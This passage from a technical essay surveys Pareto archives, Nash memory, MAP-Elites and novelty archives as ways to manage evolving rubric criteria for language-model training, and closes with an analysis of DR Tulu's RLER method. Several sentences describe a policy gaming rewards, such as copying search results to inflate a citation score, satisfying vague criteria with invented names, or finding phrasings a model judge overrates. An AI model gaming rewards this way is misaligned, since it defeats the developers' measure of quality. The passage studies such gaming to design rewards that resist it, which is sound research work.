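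De Jong's (2005) MaxSolve aims for the best average result instead of the Pareto set. It guarantees monotonic progress towards that goal, and was more efficient than IPCA for a range of settings on a test problem. However, it does not protect rare skills. In the table of answers above, Z belongs to the Pareto set because it alone is under 200 words, but MaxSolve would drop it first if space ran short because it passes the fewest tests. MaxSolve is closer to how rubric rewards work but, like them, it is sensitive to duplicates.

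Limiting an archive's size is difficult even when the tests never change. *An Empirical Investigation* compared archives used in ordinary multi-objective optimization, where the objectives are fixed, and found that several popular designs sometimes returned a set in which most solutions were not optimal.

### Nash memory

Ficici and Pollack's Nash memory (2003) stores a mixture of strategies, each with a probability. The set N contains the strategies in the current mixture, and the set M holds others in reserve. When the search finds a strategy that beats the mixture, the memory calculates a new equilibrium from everything it has stored. Strategies with a positive probability go into N, and the rest go into M.

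Rock, paper, scissors shows why the reserve matters. The memory starts with rock. Paper beats it, so paper takes over the mixture and rock moves into M. Scissors then beats paper. Wang (2017) calculates in *Turing Learning with Nash Memory* that, with rock still in M, the new equilibrium plays all three equally. No strategy beats that mixture. If the memory had deleted rock, scissors would take over and the cycle would continue. De Jong notes that limiting the size of M also removes the guarantee of monotonic progress. A limited memory can still be useful in practice, and Manning (2010) applied one to the board game Othello in *Using Resource-Limited Nash Memory to Improve an Othello Evaluation Function*.

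The original design required both sides to choose from the same strategies, so it could not pit solutions against tests. Oliehoek, de Jong and Vlassis (2006) removed this restriction in *The Parallel Nash Memory for Asymmetric Games*. *GANGs* (2017) used a version of their method to train pairs of neural networks, one that generates data and one that tries to distinguish it from real data. The method starts with a small game, solves it, searches for a strong reply to each side's mixture, adds the replies and solves the larger game. *Beyond Local Nash Equilibria for Adversarial Networks* (2018) points out that with any method that builds up a game this way, a strategy the search has not yet found may badly defeat the current mixture.

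An equilibrium mixture can be much smaller than a Pareto set, which is an advantage. But equilibria are a problem for reward criteria if the test side wins whenever a response fails. The test side can then always win with a criterion that no response can meet, such as "cites a study published tomorrow". Its best strategy is to use only that criterion, which gives the policy nothing to learn. The same criterion would do little harm in a Pareto archive because it would not distinguish between responses.

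### How accurately a small set of tests ranks solutions

A solution's score on a small, changing set of tests may differ from the score it would get on all possible tests. Objective fitness correlation measures how closely the two agree by correlating, across the current solutions, each solution's score on the evolving population of tests with its average result on every possible test. A value of 1 means the two scores agree perfectly up to a change of scale.

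Yo and de Jong measured it on a problem small enough to run every test. A solution is a rule for updating a row of nine cells, each of which is 0 or 1, based on the cell itself and its two neighbours on either side. The rule passes a test if the whole row ends up showing whichever value was in the majority at the start. There are 2⁹ = 512 possible starting rows, and therefore 512 tests. The researchers evolved 100 rules against 64 tests at a time for 200 generations, with ten runs for each of four ways of scoring:

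- Average score gives a rule credit for each test it passes, and a test credit for each rule that fails it.
- Weighted score gives a rule more credit for passing a test that few others pass, and applies the same idea to tests.
- Average informativeness combines the average score, with a weight of 0.7, and the number of distinctions, with a weight of 0.3.
- Weighted informativeness uses the same combination, but divides the credit for each distinction by the number of tests that make it.

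Weighted informativeness applies the idea behind competitive fitness sharing to pairs of solutions rather than individual wins. For example, if three criteria all rank response X above response Y, each gets a third of the credit for that distinction.

Weighted informativeness had the highest correlation, with p-values below 10⁻¹⁵ against each of the other methods. It also produced the best rules of the four. It improved as quickly per generation as a baseline that ran all 512 tests, with an eighth of the testing. The correlation started high for every method because the first tests were a random sample, then fell as the tests became more specialized. In single runs it was sometimes negative, meaning better scores on the current tests went with worse results overall.

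The p-values overstate the strength of this evidence, because each comparison paired the averages of ten runs generation by generation, and neighbouring generations are far from independent. A small p-value also doesn't mean a large difference. The advantage was also weaker on a second problem, in which programs had to determine whether a list of six bits contained an odd number of ones. There, the correlation showed no significant pattern, and running every test beat all the coevolutionary methods, although weighted informativeness was still the best of them. Yo and de Jong suggest this was partly because the solutions were tree-shaped programs and the tests were strings of bits, so the same settings did not suit both. Responses and criteria differ from each other at least as much as those programs and tests did.

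The measure transfers more easily than the scoring method. A developer could have people rate a sample of responses at several checkpoints and calculate how well the active set's rewards correlate with those ratings. A falling correlation would be a warning even if the average reward kept rising.

### Noisy judges and irrelevant criteria

When a language model judges the criteria, the fixed results that IPCA relies on are no longer available. Suppose a judge gets each mark wrong 5% of the time, independently. Response X meets all 30 criteria, and Y meets only 20 of them, so X truly dominates Y. A single criterion is enough to hide this if the judge marks X as failing it and Y as passing. The chance of that is 4.75% for each of the 20 criteria that both responses meet, and 0.25% for each of the other ten. The judge's marks show no such reversal in only about 37% of cases:

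0.9525²⁰ × 0.9975¹⁰ ≈ 0.37

In the other 63%, Y appears to have a strength that X lacks, so the archive would keep Y. Wrong marks affect a weighted average much less, because a few of them rarely cancel a ten-point lead. Taking the majority of three independent judgements per mark raises the 37% to about 87%, but requires three times as many judgements. A majority vote doesn't help if the judge makes the same mistake every time, for instance by accepting praise for the response as evidence of quality.

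Errors also accumulate, because a single false distinction can admit a criterion, which then stays permanently under IPCA's rules. Dominance also becomes less useful as the pool grows. If two responses each have an independent 50% chance of meeting any given criterion, the chance that the first does at least as well as the second on all k criteria is (3/4)ᵏ. That is 5.6% for 10 criteria and about 0.02% for 30. With a large pool, almost no response is dominated, so the archive can reject almost none of them.

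Even with perfect judging, some criteria could be irrelevant, such as "uses at least three headings". If such a criterion separated pairs that no other criterion did, IPCA would keep it permanently and weighted informativeness would give it extra credit. This problem doesn't arise in Compare-on-One or the cell problem, because every test there is part of the definition of success, so any distinction is informative. De Jong and Pollack's ideal evaluation would not remove the problem, because it is ideal only with respect to the tests that could exist, and those include any number of irrelevant criteria that a language model could write.

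A pool could instead count a distinction only when it matches an outside reference. For instance, people could compare pairs of responses, and a criterion would enter the pool if it usually favoured the response they preferred and separated some pairs that the active set left tied. An irrelevant criterion should match their preferences about half the time. If the rule required agreement on at least 15 of 20 separated pairs, an irrelevant criterion would have about a 2% chance of passing by luck. If a writer proposed 100 such criteria, about two would still enter the pool, so each admitted criterion would need another check on new pairs later in the run.

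## MAP-Elites and novelty archives: keeping the best of each kind

A Pareto archive such as IPCA keeps every test that has helped to tell solutions apart, so it can grow without limit. Quality-diversity search, another branch of evolutionary computation, sorts items into kinds and keeps only the best it finds of each kind. Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley, who developed an early version in 2011, compared the usual practice of making all solutions compete on one measure to judging butterflies, bacteria, bears and badgers by their speed. If the criteria in a pool competed only within their kind, a new criterion about sources could replace another criterion about sources, but never the only criterion about length.

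### How MAP-Elites fills a grid

The most widely used quality-diversity algorithm is MAP-Elites, described by Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*. The user chooses a measure of performance and a few features, then divides the range of each feature into bins. For robot designs, performance might be speed and the features might be height and weight. Each combination of a height bin and a weight bin is a cell, which holds at most one design. The algorithm places some random designs in their cells, then repeats four steps:

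1. Pick an occupied cell at random and make a changed copy of its occupant.
2. Test the copy to measure its features and its performance.
3. Find the cell that matches those features.
4. Store the copy if the cell is empty. If the cell is occupied, keep whichever of the two performs better and discard the other.

The same loop could run on criteria, with a language model rewriting a stored criterion in the first step. The features could be a criterion's topic and how many responses meet it. Performance could be measured on pairs where only one response meets the criterion, as the share in which people preferred that response. An irrelevant criterion would score about 0.5.

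| | Evidence | Structure | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than half of responses meet it | "cites a source for each claim", 0.80 | empty | empty |
| At least half meet it | "cites at least one source", 0.70 | "answers in the first paragraph", 0.65 | "is under 200 words", 0.60 |

Archive coverage is the share of cells that hold an item, here 4/6 or 67%. This differs from the coverage of known failures, because a full grid may still miss many failures. *Large Language Models as In-context AI Generators for Quality-Diversity* (Lim, Flageat and Cully, 2024) defines the QD-score as the sum of the performance of all stored items, which here is 0.80 + 0.70 + 0.65 + 0.60 = 2.75.

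The writer then proposes three more criteria, each met by fewer than half of the responses. "Gives a page number for each source" scores 0.75, lower than the criterion already in its cell, so it does not enter the archive. "Links each claim to a study" scores 0.90 and replaces that criterion, which raises the QD-score to 2.85. "Uses at least three headings" scores 0.50, no better than chance, but enters because its cell is empty. Archive coverage rises to 83% and the QD-score to 3.35.

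The useless criterion therefore improved the QD-score five times as much as the good one. The standard algorithm accepts anything into an empty cell because a poor robot may still be a step towards a good one. But a poor criterion would go straight into the reward, so a criterion grid needs a minimum score for entry. The grid's QD-score should also count only the part of each score above 0.5.

Mouret and Clune tested MAP-Elites on small neural networks that recognised patterns on both halves of an eight-pixel retina. The features were a network's connection cost and how far it divided into separate modules. In 20 runs, MAP-Elites filled more cells, and with better networks, than ordinary evolution, random sampling or Lehman and Stanley's method. It also found the best single network, even though that was ordinary evolution's only goal. The ancestors of the best networks were often in distant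 parts of the grid, which suggests that solutions of one kind served as starting points for another. Mouret and Clune call these results preliminary, but other researchers have since used the algorithm widely.

### The cells fix what counts as different

The grid above never holds more than six criteria, however many the writer proposes, because its cells were chosen in advance. A poor choice of cells does lasting damage. "States how certain the evidence is" and "links each claim to a study" test different things, but both belong in the evidence column. If fewer than half of the responses meet each of them, they share a cell and the grid keeps only one. A poor choice can also separate criteria that test the same thing. If the cells were based on the number of words in a criterion, a short and a long phrasing of the same requirement would each get a cell.

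The layout of the cells also affects how much each kind of criterion counts. If every stored criterion has weight 1 and a developer divides evidence into four cells but keeps length as one, evidence counts four times as much as length, perhaps without the developer intending it.

Adding features allows finer distinctions but multiplies the number of cells. With ten bins per feature, two features give 100 cells and six give a million. Many of these cells may be impossible to fill because their feature values may never occur together. Bahlous-Boldi, Janmohamed and colleagues (2025), in *Dominated Novelty Search*, add that a grid needs limits for each feature before the search begins, when the range the items will cover may be unknown.

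### Novelty archives

Novelty search, which Lehman and Stanley also introduced, has no cells. It ignores performance and rewards an item for being far from anything seen before. The novelty score of an item x is its mean distance to its k nearest neighbours:

novelty(x) = (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₖ) / k

where d₁ is the distance to the nearest neighbour, d₂ the distance to the next, and so on. For criteria, the distance could be the share of stored responses that two criteria mark differently. Suppose that a new criterion's distances to three others are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. With k = 2, its novelty is (0.1 + 0.3)/2 = 0.2.

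The item enters the archive if its novelty exceeds a threshold, which *A Substrate-Independent Framework to Characterise Reservoir Computers* (2018) calls ρ_min. With a threshold of 0.25, the criterion in the example would not enter. The archive also helps prevent cycling, because a region the population visited earlier no longer counts as new.

As the archive fills up, new items tend to have closer neighbours, so they are less likely to be novel enough to enter. Many implementations adjust the entry threshold to control this. *General Subpopulation Framework and Taming the Conflict Inside Populations* (2019) describes a scheme that raises the threshold when too many items enter, which controls the archive's growth rate but doesn't limit its size. Coninx (2021) points out in *BR-NS* that the computation needed to find neighbours grows slightly faster than the archive, so in practice the archive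 needs a size limit. Distances also become less informative when each item has many features.

The computation needed to find neighbours would matter less for criteria. Getting a new criterion's marks on 50 stored responses would take 50 calls to the judge, whereas comparing those marks with the marks of 1,000 stored criteria is simple arithmetic. The active set still takes the most compute, and a novelty archive does not limit its size.

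Later archives combine distance with performance. In what Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues call Threshold-Elites, a new item enters the archive if it is far enough from its nearest neighbour. If it is too close, it can still replace that neighbour by beating it on both performance and novelty. For criteria, this replacement rule would reduce the lock-in that ordinary duplicate filters can cause. But the right distance threshold varies from task to task and is hard to find.

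### Changing the rules of competition

*Using Centroidal Voronoi Tessellations to Scale Up the Multi-dimensional Archive of Phenotypic Elites* (Vassiliades, Chatzilygeroudis and Mouret, 2016) introduces CVT-MAP-Elites, which lets the user choose the number of cells directly. The method spreads that many centres evenly through the space of features and assigns each item to the nearest centre. An archive can therefore have 1,000 cells whether it uses two features or twenty. The user must still choose the features and their limits in advance, and some cells may be unreachable.

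CMA-MAE makes the competition within each cell less strict. As *Training Diverse High-Dimensional Controllers by Scaling Covariance Matrix Adaptation MAP-Annealing* (2022) explains, each cell has a threshold t, and a newcomer with performance f enters if f is higher than t. The threshold then moves part of the way towards f:

new t = (1 − α) × old t + α × f

The threshold jumps to the newcomer's performance when α = 1, as in ordinary MAP-Elites, and never moves when α = 0, so the search optimizes performance alone. Values in between let the search spend longer improving a promising region before the thresholds there become hard to beat. For example, if t starts at 0 and α is 0.1, a newcomer that scores 0.8 raises the threshold only to 0.08, so a different item that scores 0.5 can still take the cell. After ten such newcomers, the threshold is 0.52 and the weaker item can no longer enter.

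This would make it harder for a criterion to keep a cell just because it arrived first. However, a worse item can displace a better one, so the system has to record the best items separately. The thresholds also only go up, which is a problem if a stored criterion becomes less useful as the policy improves.

Dominated Novelty Search, proposed by Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, removes both the cells and the distance threshold. It gives each item a competition score, the mean distance to the k nearest items that perform better. An item that nothing outperforms gets an infinite score. The archive keeps the N items with the highest scores, so an item can stay in the archive by performing well or by being unlike everything that performs better.

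Suppose there is room for two criteria, and k = 1:

| Criterion | Performance | Distance to nearest better criterion |
|---|---|---|
| "Cites a source for each claim" | 0.80 | infinite |
| "Links each claim to a study" | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| "Is under 200 words" | 0.60 | 0.40 |

Ranking by performance would keep the two criteria about sources. Dominated Novelty Search keeps the first and the third. But if the writer adds "uses at least three headings", with a performance of 0.50 and a distance of 0.50 from each of the others, that criterion replaces "is under 200 words". As with the empty cell, the rule needs a relevance check before criteria compete.

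In ten runs per task, Dominated Novelty Search had significantly better QD-scores and archive coverage than MAP-Elites on two of three simulated walking tasks. The two methods performed about equally on the third, where the grid happened to match the behaviours the robot could reach. In a maze task, Dominated Novelty Search still outperformed MAP-Elites even when each robot was described by 30 positions along its path, which would require a grid with 60 dimensions. The method's developers ran these tests themselves. Users still have to choose k, N and the measure of distance.

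### Elites that won by luck

MAP-Elites normally tests an item once and keeps the score. If the test is noisy, an item with a lucky score can keep its cell even when better items are tested later. *Enhancing MAP-Elites with Multiple Parallel Evolution Strategies* (2023) notes that the standard algorithms therefore return archives that perform worse than their recorded scores.

The effect can be large for criteria. Suppose a cell receives 20 criteria, each with a true rate of favouring the preferred response of 60%, and the system scores each one on 20 pairs. There is about a 65% chance that at least one of them scores 80% or more. If one does, a better criterion, with a true rate of 75%, has at most a 23% chance of beating that score in its own test.

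The most common remedy is to test each item several times and average the results. With 200 pairs instead of 20, a 60% criterion would almost never score 80%, but the judge would have ten times as much work. *Empirical analysis of PGA-MAP-Elites for Neuroevolution in Uncertain Domains* (2022) describes adaptive sampling, which needs fewer tests because it is more selective about which items get extra ones. It also removes items whose features too often fall outside their cell when measured again.

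*Fast and stable MAP-Elites in noisy domains using deep grids* (Flageat and Cully, 2020) avoids repeated tests by estimating an item's performance from similar items already tried. On three noisy tasks, the method handled errors in the measured features better than earlier methods and needed fewer tests. It assumes that similar items perform similarly, which is doubtful for criteria that only share a topic.

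A criterion's score can also go out of date. "Cites a source for each claim" may separate responses well early in training, but later nearly every response may meet it. If the archive scores criteria by how well they separate responses and never remeasures them, the old score will keep better criteria out of that cell. If it does remeasure them, the criterion will lose its cell and the system will discard it, even though the policy may later stop citing sources. One solution is to score criteria on a fixed set of response pairs that people have ranked, which doesn't change with the policy. Another is to store replaced criteria instead of deleting them.

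### Letting models and people supply the measures

*Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* (2023) introduced QDAIF, a version of MAP-Elites in which a language model scores both quality and diversity. This allows it to use traits that a short program can't measure, such as whether a story is romantic. In one experiment, GPT-4 wrote poems, rated them from 1 to 10 and sorted them into 25 cells by genre and tone. After 200 attempts, QDAIF's QD-score was 130, compared with 76 for poems written without guidance.

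The best version of QDAIF told the model which genre and tone to aim for, but asking for good poems in randomly chosen genres and tones worked about as well. When the cells have names and the model can follow instructions, much of the benefit may come from asking for what is missing. A system with a gap in its pool of criteria could likewise ask for "a criterion about structure that most responses fail" and rely less on chance to fill it.

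QDAIF's advantage was also smaller in people's ratings than in the model's. In the model's ratings, QDAIF had clearly higher QD-scores than every alternative for short stories and opinion pieces. When people rated a sample, QDAIF scored 0.772 and a fixed prompt with three examples scored 0.767, and the fixed prompt's texts had higher average quality. The raters were members of the research team and colleagues, who did not know which method had produced each text. The model's ratings mostly matched theirs, but less so among texts to which the model gave nearly perfect scores. The researchers suspect that the search had found phrasings that the model rated highly but people did not. A grid that keeps the highest-scoring text in each cell would tend to collect these texts.

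QDAIF still requires someone to name the kinds of diversity. When it sorted stories by whether the hero was the spy or the politician, many of the stories neglected how the two characters interacted.

When a model judges whether something is new without any defined axes, a growing archive is poor evidence that the archive covers a wider range. In *QD-Rec* (2026), a language model compared each proposed recommendation with its nearest neighbours in the archive and decided whether it was novel. The archive kept growing, but the average distance between its entries changed little after about 100 evaluations. The entries were not necessarily duplicates, since filling gaps between existing items need not raise the average distance.

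*Quality Diversity through Human Feedback* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduces QDHF, a method that learns its measure of diversity from human judgements. QDHF shows a person three items and asks which of the last two is more like the first. It uses many such answers to learn a small set of features that places similar items close together, and MAP-Elites uses these features for its grid. As the search finds better items, QDHF collects new judgements, updates the features and sorts the items again.

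A comparison version learned the features once, from random items at the start, and never updated them, which tests fairly directly what happens when the cells are fixed early. On a simulated robot arm, all the solutions found during the search together earned a QD-score of 72.5 out of 100 with updating, 54.5 without it, and 74.8 with features that directly measured the arm's position. On a maze task, the scores were 42.0 with updating, 35.6 without it, and 42.7 with directly measured features. The similarity judgements in both tasks came from a formula based on true positions, so they were more consistent than people's would be.

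Updating can remove items from the archive, because items that used to be in different cells may land in the same one. On the arm task, the final archive scored 56.4, compared with 72.5 for everything the search had found. On the maze task, the final archive was no better than the one with fixed features. A system that redraws the cells of a criterion pool during training should therefore keep a record of the criteria that lose their places.

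### Archives of reward functions

The closest work to an archive of reward functions comes from robotics. *Autonomously Acquiring Robot Manipulation Skills with Language-Driven Quality-Diversity* (Garrabé, Khoramshahi and Doncieux, 2026) starts with a task in plain language, such as "grasp the mug". GPT-4o then writes a test for success and three fitness functions, which measure progress. For the mug, the fitness functions measured the mug's height, how close the gripper was to it, and whether the two were touching.

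The model also writes the measures of diversity. It proposes four moments at which to observe the robot, such as its first contact with the mug, and four things to record, such as the gripper's position. Combining them gives 16 measures, each with its own grid. The system assigns every motion the robot tries to a cell in each grid, and keeps the motion if it is the best in any of those cells. After a short trial of each of the three fitness functions, the system keeps the one that led to the most successes, along with all 16 measures of diversity.

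The researchers compared this with a version in which the model wrote only one function of each type, and with functions written by experts. They ran each method five times per task with the same number of evaluations. To judge diversity independently, they counted how many cells the successful motions filled in a grid designed by hand:

| Task | Sets of generated functions | One generated function of each type | Functions written by experts |
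|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp a mug | 375.5 | 140.5 | 5.8 |
| Open a drawer | 334.4 | 97.0 | 113.2 |
| Turn on a tap | 85.0 | 85.0 | 85.0 |
| Push a mug | 140.6 | 137.6 | 109.8 |

The sets made a large difference on the two harder tasks, though results varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 180.5 for grasping. The expert functions' grids recorded meaningful differences between motions but gave the search few easy cells to start from, which helps explain their low scores. Garrabé and colleagues expect them to catch up in longer runs. The experiment changed the number of fitness functions and diversity measures together, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

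The archive in this study stores motions, and the search ends up using a single fitness function, so the study is better evidence for keeping several measures of difference at once than for keeping several rewards. By analogy, a criterion pool could have one small grid for topics and another for failures, and keep any criterion that is the best in its cell in either grid.

*Discovering Reinforcement Learning Interfaces with Large Language Models* (Jaswal, Baghel and Chopra, 2026) presents LIMEN, which builds an archive of reward functions for simulated robots and puzzles. A language model writes pairs of programs, one that determines what the agent observes and one that computes its reward. LIMEN trains an agent from scratch with each pair and measures how often the agent completes the task. It sorts the pairs into a grid by the number of observed features and the length of the reward program.

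On a puzzle about placing one object beside another, the best pair reached 97% success, while 30 pairs that the model wrote independently averaged 2.1%. But the full method also showed the model its earlier failures and best programs, and no experiment removed only the grid. The grid had little opportunity to affect the results, since each run produced only 30 candidates and filled 15 to 20 cells. Program length is a weak measure of diversity, because two programs of different lengths can compute the same reward.

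Some of LIMEN's elites appear to have been lucky. The best pair for a four-legged robot had a 55% success rate over three training runs during the search, but 48% over ten new runs. For a robot arm, the rate fell from 67% to 45%. On the two harder puzzles, the rate rose on retraining, but those agents also trained for longer.

LIMEN selects one reward program at the end, whereas a rubric adds up many criteria. No published experiment appears to have used MAP-Elites or a novelty archive to manage written reward criteria, so any design for doing so is an extrapolation.

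### What a cell could be for criteria

The simplest cell is a topic, such as evidence or structure, which a language model can assign from the text of a criterion. Two systems already use such labels in language-model training, but not for criteria. *DéjàQ* (2026) sorts training problems into categories and keeps the best problem in each.

*EliteReplay* (Moussa, Lee and Kumar, 2026) stores correct solutions to database questions in an archive. Each cell combines a label for the general approach with structural features of the code, and a shorter solution replaces a longer one. The system fills the archive before training, then mixes imitation of the stored solutions into GRPO with a weight of 5%. The trained model kept 62% of the correct strategies that the original model had used, compared with 34–39% for other training methods. The archive preserved variety because running the code had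 confirmed that every entry was correct. No comparable check exists for a criterion, and a topic label does not show whether a criterion is relevant.

A cell could instead be a known failure, such as an invented source or self-praise in an answer. It would hold the criterion that catches this failure most reliably without penalising good responses. Archive coverage would then be the share of known failures that the pool catches. One criterion could hold several cells, and the pool could never contain more criteria than there are known failures. The developer adds a cell when people report a new failure, so the pool's growth depends on outside evidence rather than on how many criteria the writer produces. But an unreported failure has no cell, so the archive would have no place for a useful criterion that catches it. A looser version would drop the cells and compare criteria by how much the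 failures they flag overlap.

The third possibility is the pattern of scores that a criterion gives to a fixed set of stored responses, which avoids relying on the criterion's wording. *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation* (Mouret, 2018) makes the related point that evolved solutions can behave very differently even when their underlying descriptions are much alike. "Valid JSON" and "has the required keys" are a similar case. With 20 stored responses, yes-or-no scores can form more than a million patterns, so a grid with a cell for each is impractical. A fixed number of centres or Dominated Novelty Search would suit this measure better.

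The judge's errors set a lower limit on the distance threshold for treating two criteria as different. If the judge gets 5% of marks wrong, independently, two copies of the same criterion will disagree on 9.5% of responses on average, so a threshold below about 0.1 would let many duplicates in. A criterion with random marks disagrees with every other criterion on about half of the responses, so any threshold that admits useful criteria will probably admit it too.

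Opposite criteria, such as "is under 200 words" and "is at least 200 words", disagree on every response, so the distance between them is the greatest possible. With equal weights they cancel out, because every response meets exactly one of them. If distance were based on the absolute value of the correlation instead, the two would count as the same kind, and the archive would keep only the one that agrees better with people's preferences.

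## DR Tulu: permanent starting criteria and a buffer ranked by score spread

DR Tulu is a research agent that searches the web and scientific papers, then writes a long answer with citations. Shao and colleagues, who presented it at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, trained it with a method they call Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics (RLER). RLER keeps criteria because the current responses score differently on them, not because the criteria differ from one another, as a grid or a novelty archive would.

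DR Tulu started with Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and first trained it to imitate research sessions, most of them written by GPT-5. It then ran RLER for 4,000 steps over 70 days. During RLER, the model's average score on four tests of long answers rose from 53.9 to 65.6, about level with OpenAI's Deep Research at 64.9.

### How the buffer works

Each prompt has its own two-part pool of criteria. For the permanent part, the system runs a web or paper search before training, and GPT-4.1-mini writes criteria from the results, including at least five things that a good answer must contain. These criteria count towards the reward for the whole run. About 4,000 of the 9,000 training prompts came from the *Rubrics as Rewards* data with criteria already attached, and the system used those criteria instead.

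The other part, the buffer, changes each time training returns to the prompt:

1. The policy writes eight responses, running its own searches for each.
2. GPT-4.1 reads the responses, their search results and the existing criteria. It proposes up to five new criteria, or none if the existing ones already cover the differences it finds.
3. GPT-4.1-mini, as the judge, scores every response on the permanent, stored and new criteria. A score is 0, 0.5 or 1.
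4. These scores determine the rewards for the GRPO update.
5. The system calculates the standard deviation of the scores on each stored or new criterion. It deletes those with a standard deviation of zero and keeps the five with the highest for the next visit.

The new criteria can be positive or negative. Positive ones describe strengths or facts that some responses contain but the pool does not yet cover. Negative ones describe faults, such as copying search results word for word to raise the citation score.

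Shao and colleagues write that their rule "filters, merges, and ranks" criteria, but the published algorithm has no merging step. Avoiding duplicates therefore seems to depend on instructing GPT-4.1 not to repeat existing criteria. If it repeats one anyway, both copies will have about the same score spread and can take two of the five places.

With this limit, each visit to a prompt involves at most ten non-permanent criteria, or 80 judgements. But training returned to each prompt only about once every 275 steps, so the filter chooses criteria for the policy using scores from a much earlier version of it.

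### What the ablations show

The 11.7-point gain came from the whole recipe, which also rewarded correct formatting, searching and accurate citations. To find out how much the criteria mattered, Shao and colleagues ran shorter experiments that changed only parts of the recipe.

One experiment compared three kinds of fixed criteria over 500 training steps, starting from an earlier checkpoint. General criteria covered the same four qualities, such as thoroughness and coherence, for every question. For each question, a language model also wrote closed-book criteria from memory and search-based criteria using search results. The table separates SQAv2, a test on scientific literature that also grades citations, from the other three tests.

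| Criteria | SQAv2 | Mean of the other three tests | Mean of all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting checkpoint) | 73.4 | 48.5 | 54.7 |
| General | 80.6 | 46.2 | 54.8 |
| Closed-book | 83.2 | 46.3 | 55.6 |
| Search-based | 82.8 | 48.0 | 56.7 |

Search-based criteria did best on average, but all of the net improvement came from SQAv2. Some of that improvement may be due to the separate citation reward, which Shao and colleagues left on for the first 650 steps of their ablations. On the other tests, search-based criteria left the model's scores roughly unchanged, while the other two kinds lowered them by more than two points.

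One likely reason is that search makes criteria more specific. Of the search-based criteria, 56% stated a particular fact an answer should contain, compared with 22% of the closed-book ones. A criterion like "mentions benchmarks A and B" is harder to fake than "discusses benchmarks", which a policy can satisfy with a passing mention or an invented name.

Adding evolving criteria to the search-based ones raised the average by up to 2 points in runs of 2,500 steps, and the gap widened as training went on. Shao and colleagues attribute this to new knowledge that the policy finds in its searches. A policy may also learn more from criteria that address its current errors than from a better list that never changes. *MetaRubric* (2026) describes another system that revises its criteria during training. When its developers retrained a model with the final criteria from the start, the new model recovered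 only 5.0% and 20.7% of the gains in two comparisons.

This ablation added the new criteria and the rule for choosing among them together, so it does not test the ranking rule separately. No run kept five random criteria, or the five newest, for comparison. The gain may also depend on the task. Tian and colleagues adapted RLER to writing video scripts and measured 70.37 with it and 71.98 with fixed criteria.

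RLER still worked when Qwen3-8B, a much weaker model, replaced the GPT models as both criteria writer and judge. The average score after 1,000 steps was 58.3, compared with 59.6 with the GPT models. Training also started from Qwen3-8B, so the gains can't come only from knowledge transferred from GPT-4.1. But the result doesn't show that Qwen3-8B's new criteria were useful. Testing this would require a run with the same judge and only the permanent criteria, which may still have come from GPT-4.1-mini.

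### What a high spread can mean

For pass-or-fail scores, the standard deviation is the square root of the variance q(1 − q), so it too peaks when half the group fails, at 0.50. Suppose that the buffer for a medical question contains seven criteria after a visit:

| Criterion | Responses that fail, out of 8 | Standard deviation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "States how certain the evidence is" | 4 | 0.50 | Kept |
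| "Uses at least three headings" | 4 | 0.50 | Kept |
| "Answers in the first paragraph" | 5 | 0.48 | Kept |
| "Is under 500 words" | 3 | 0.48 | Kept |
| "Mentions side effects" | 2 | 0.43 | Kept |
| "Contains no invented sources" | 1 | 0.33 | Deleted |
| "Contains no program code" | 0 | 0.00 | Deleted |

It makes sense to prefer an even split because it distinguishes between the most pairs of responses. But the standard deviation doesn't measure how serious a fault is, so the rule keeps a requirement for headings and deletes the check for invented sources.

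That check could have given a strong signal. If it were the only criterion, the response with the invented source would get an advantage of −2.65 and the others +0.38. The rule also lowers the rank of criteria that are working. As the policy learns to avoid a fault, failures may fall from four in eight to one in eight, and the criterion then drops in rank before the policy has fully learned to avoid the fault.

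Because partly meeting a criterion earns half marks, a criterion that separates excellent answers from adequate ones can also rank below one that a single response fails outright. If four responses fully meet the first criterion and four partly meet it, its standard deviation is only 0.25.

A high spread can also come from the judge. Some criteria, such as "shows real insight", may be so vague that the judge in effect passes or fails each response by coin toss. Such scores have a standard deviation of 0.50 in the long run, the highest possible, and an average of 0.46 in groups of eight responses. In 93% of those groups, the coin-toss criterion ranks above a criterion that only one of the eight responses fails.

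Yin, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *RAR²*, split the variance of the marks into two parts:

variance of the marks = variance of pᵢ + average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the chance that the judge passes response i. The first part reflects real differences between responses, as the judge sees them, and the second is noise. If half the responses always pass and half always fail, the variance is 0.25 + 0. If the judge tosses a coin for every response, it is 0 + 0.25. With one mark per response, as in RLER, the two cases look the same.

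Yin and colleagues therefore had the judge mark each response five times on every criterion. They left a criterion out of the reward if most of the variation in its average marks was probably noise. Unstable criteria supplied more than 40% of the training signal on HealthBench. Across five test sets, a 4-billion-parameter model averaged 30.62 when trained on all the criteria, 32.10 with a method that favours criteria with high contrast, and 33.71 with their filter. The three methods ranked in the same order on a larger model. Contrast is a useful guide, but it works better with a check on the judge's consistency.

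The check takes five times as many judge calls as a single mark. A fix needing fewer calls would be to make the judge always give its most likely answer. This made the marks more stable, but Yin and colleagues found that it lowered agreement with human experts by more than 15%. Even perfectly consistent marks would not reveal irrelevant criteria, since a judge can count headings reliably. Identifying those criteria still requires a comparison with an outside measure of quality.

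The last problem is that the standard deviation can be zero by chance. If a fault occurs in 2% of responses, no response in a group of eight will have it 85% of the time (0.98⁸ ≈ 0.85). The filter then deletes the criterion, although the policy has not changed. Even for a fault in 10% of responses, this happens 43% of the time.

Deleting a criterion does harm only if the fault it targeted reappears. GPT-4.1 must then detect the fault again among eight long responses and write a new criterion for it. If it does, the new criterion counts immediately, so RLER can recover from a mistaken deletion. Keeping the old criterion would have been more reliable, because the judge would have checked for the fault every time training returned to the prompt.

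The filter also deletes criteria that every response fails, including ones that the policy could still learn to meet. *RuACT* tracked 931 criteria that all eight responses failed at the start. After 200 steps of ordinary GRPO, for 35% of these criteria, at least one of eight new responses succeeded. Some of this was luck rather than learning, since without training, samples of 32 responses contained a success for 17% of such criteria. Still, immediate deletion would have removed many criteria that became useful within 200 steps.

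### What the permanent criteria protect and what they lock in

The filter does not apply to the permanent criteria. If "cites a source for each claim" is one of them, it counts again as soon as one response stops citing sources, which would have prevented the flipped signs in the early example. This protection requires only eight judgements per visit.

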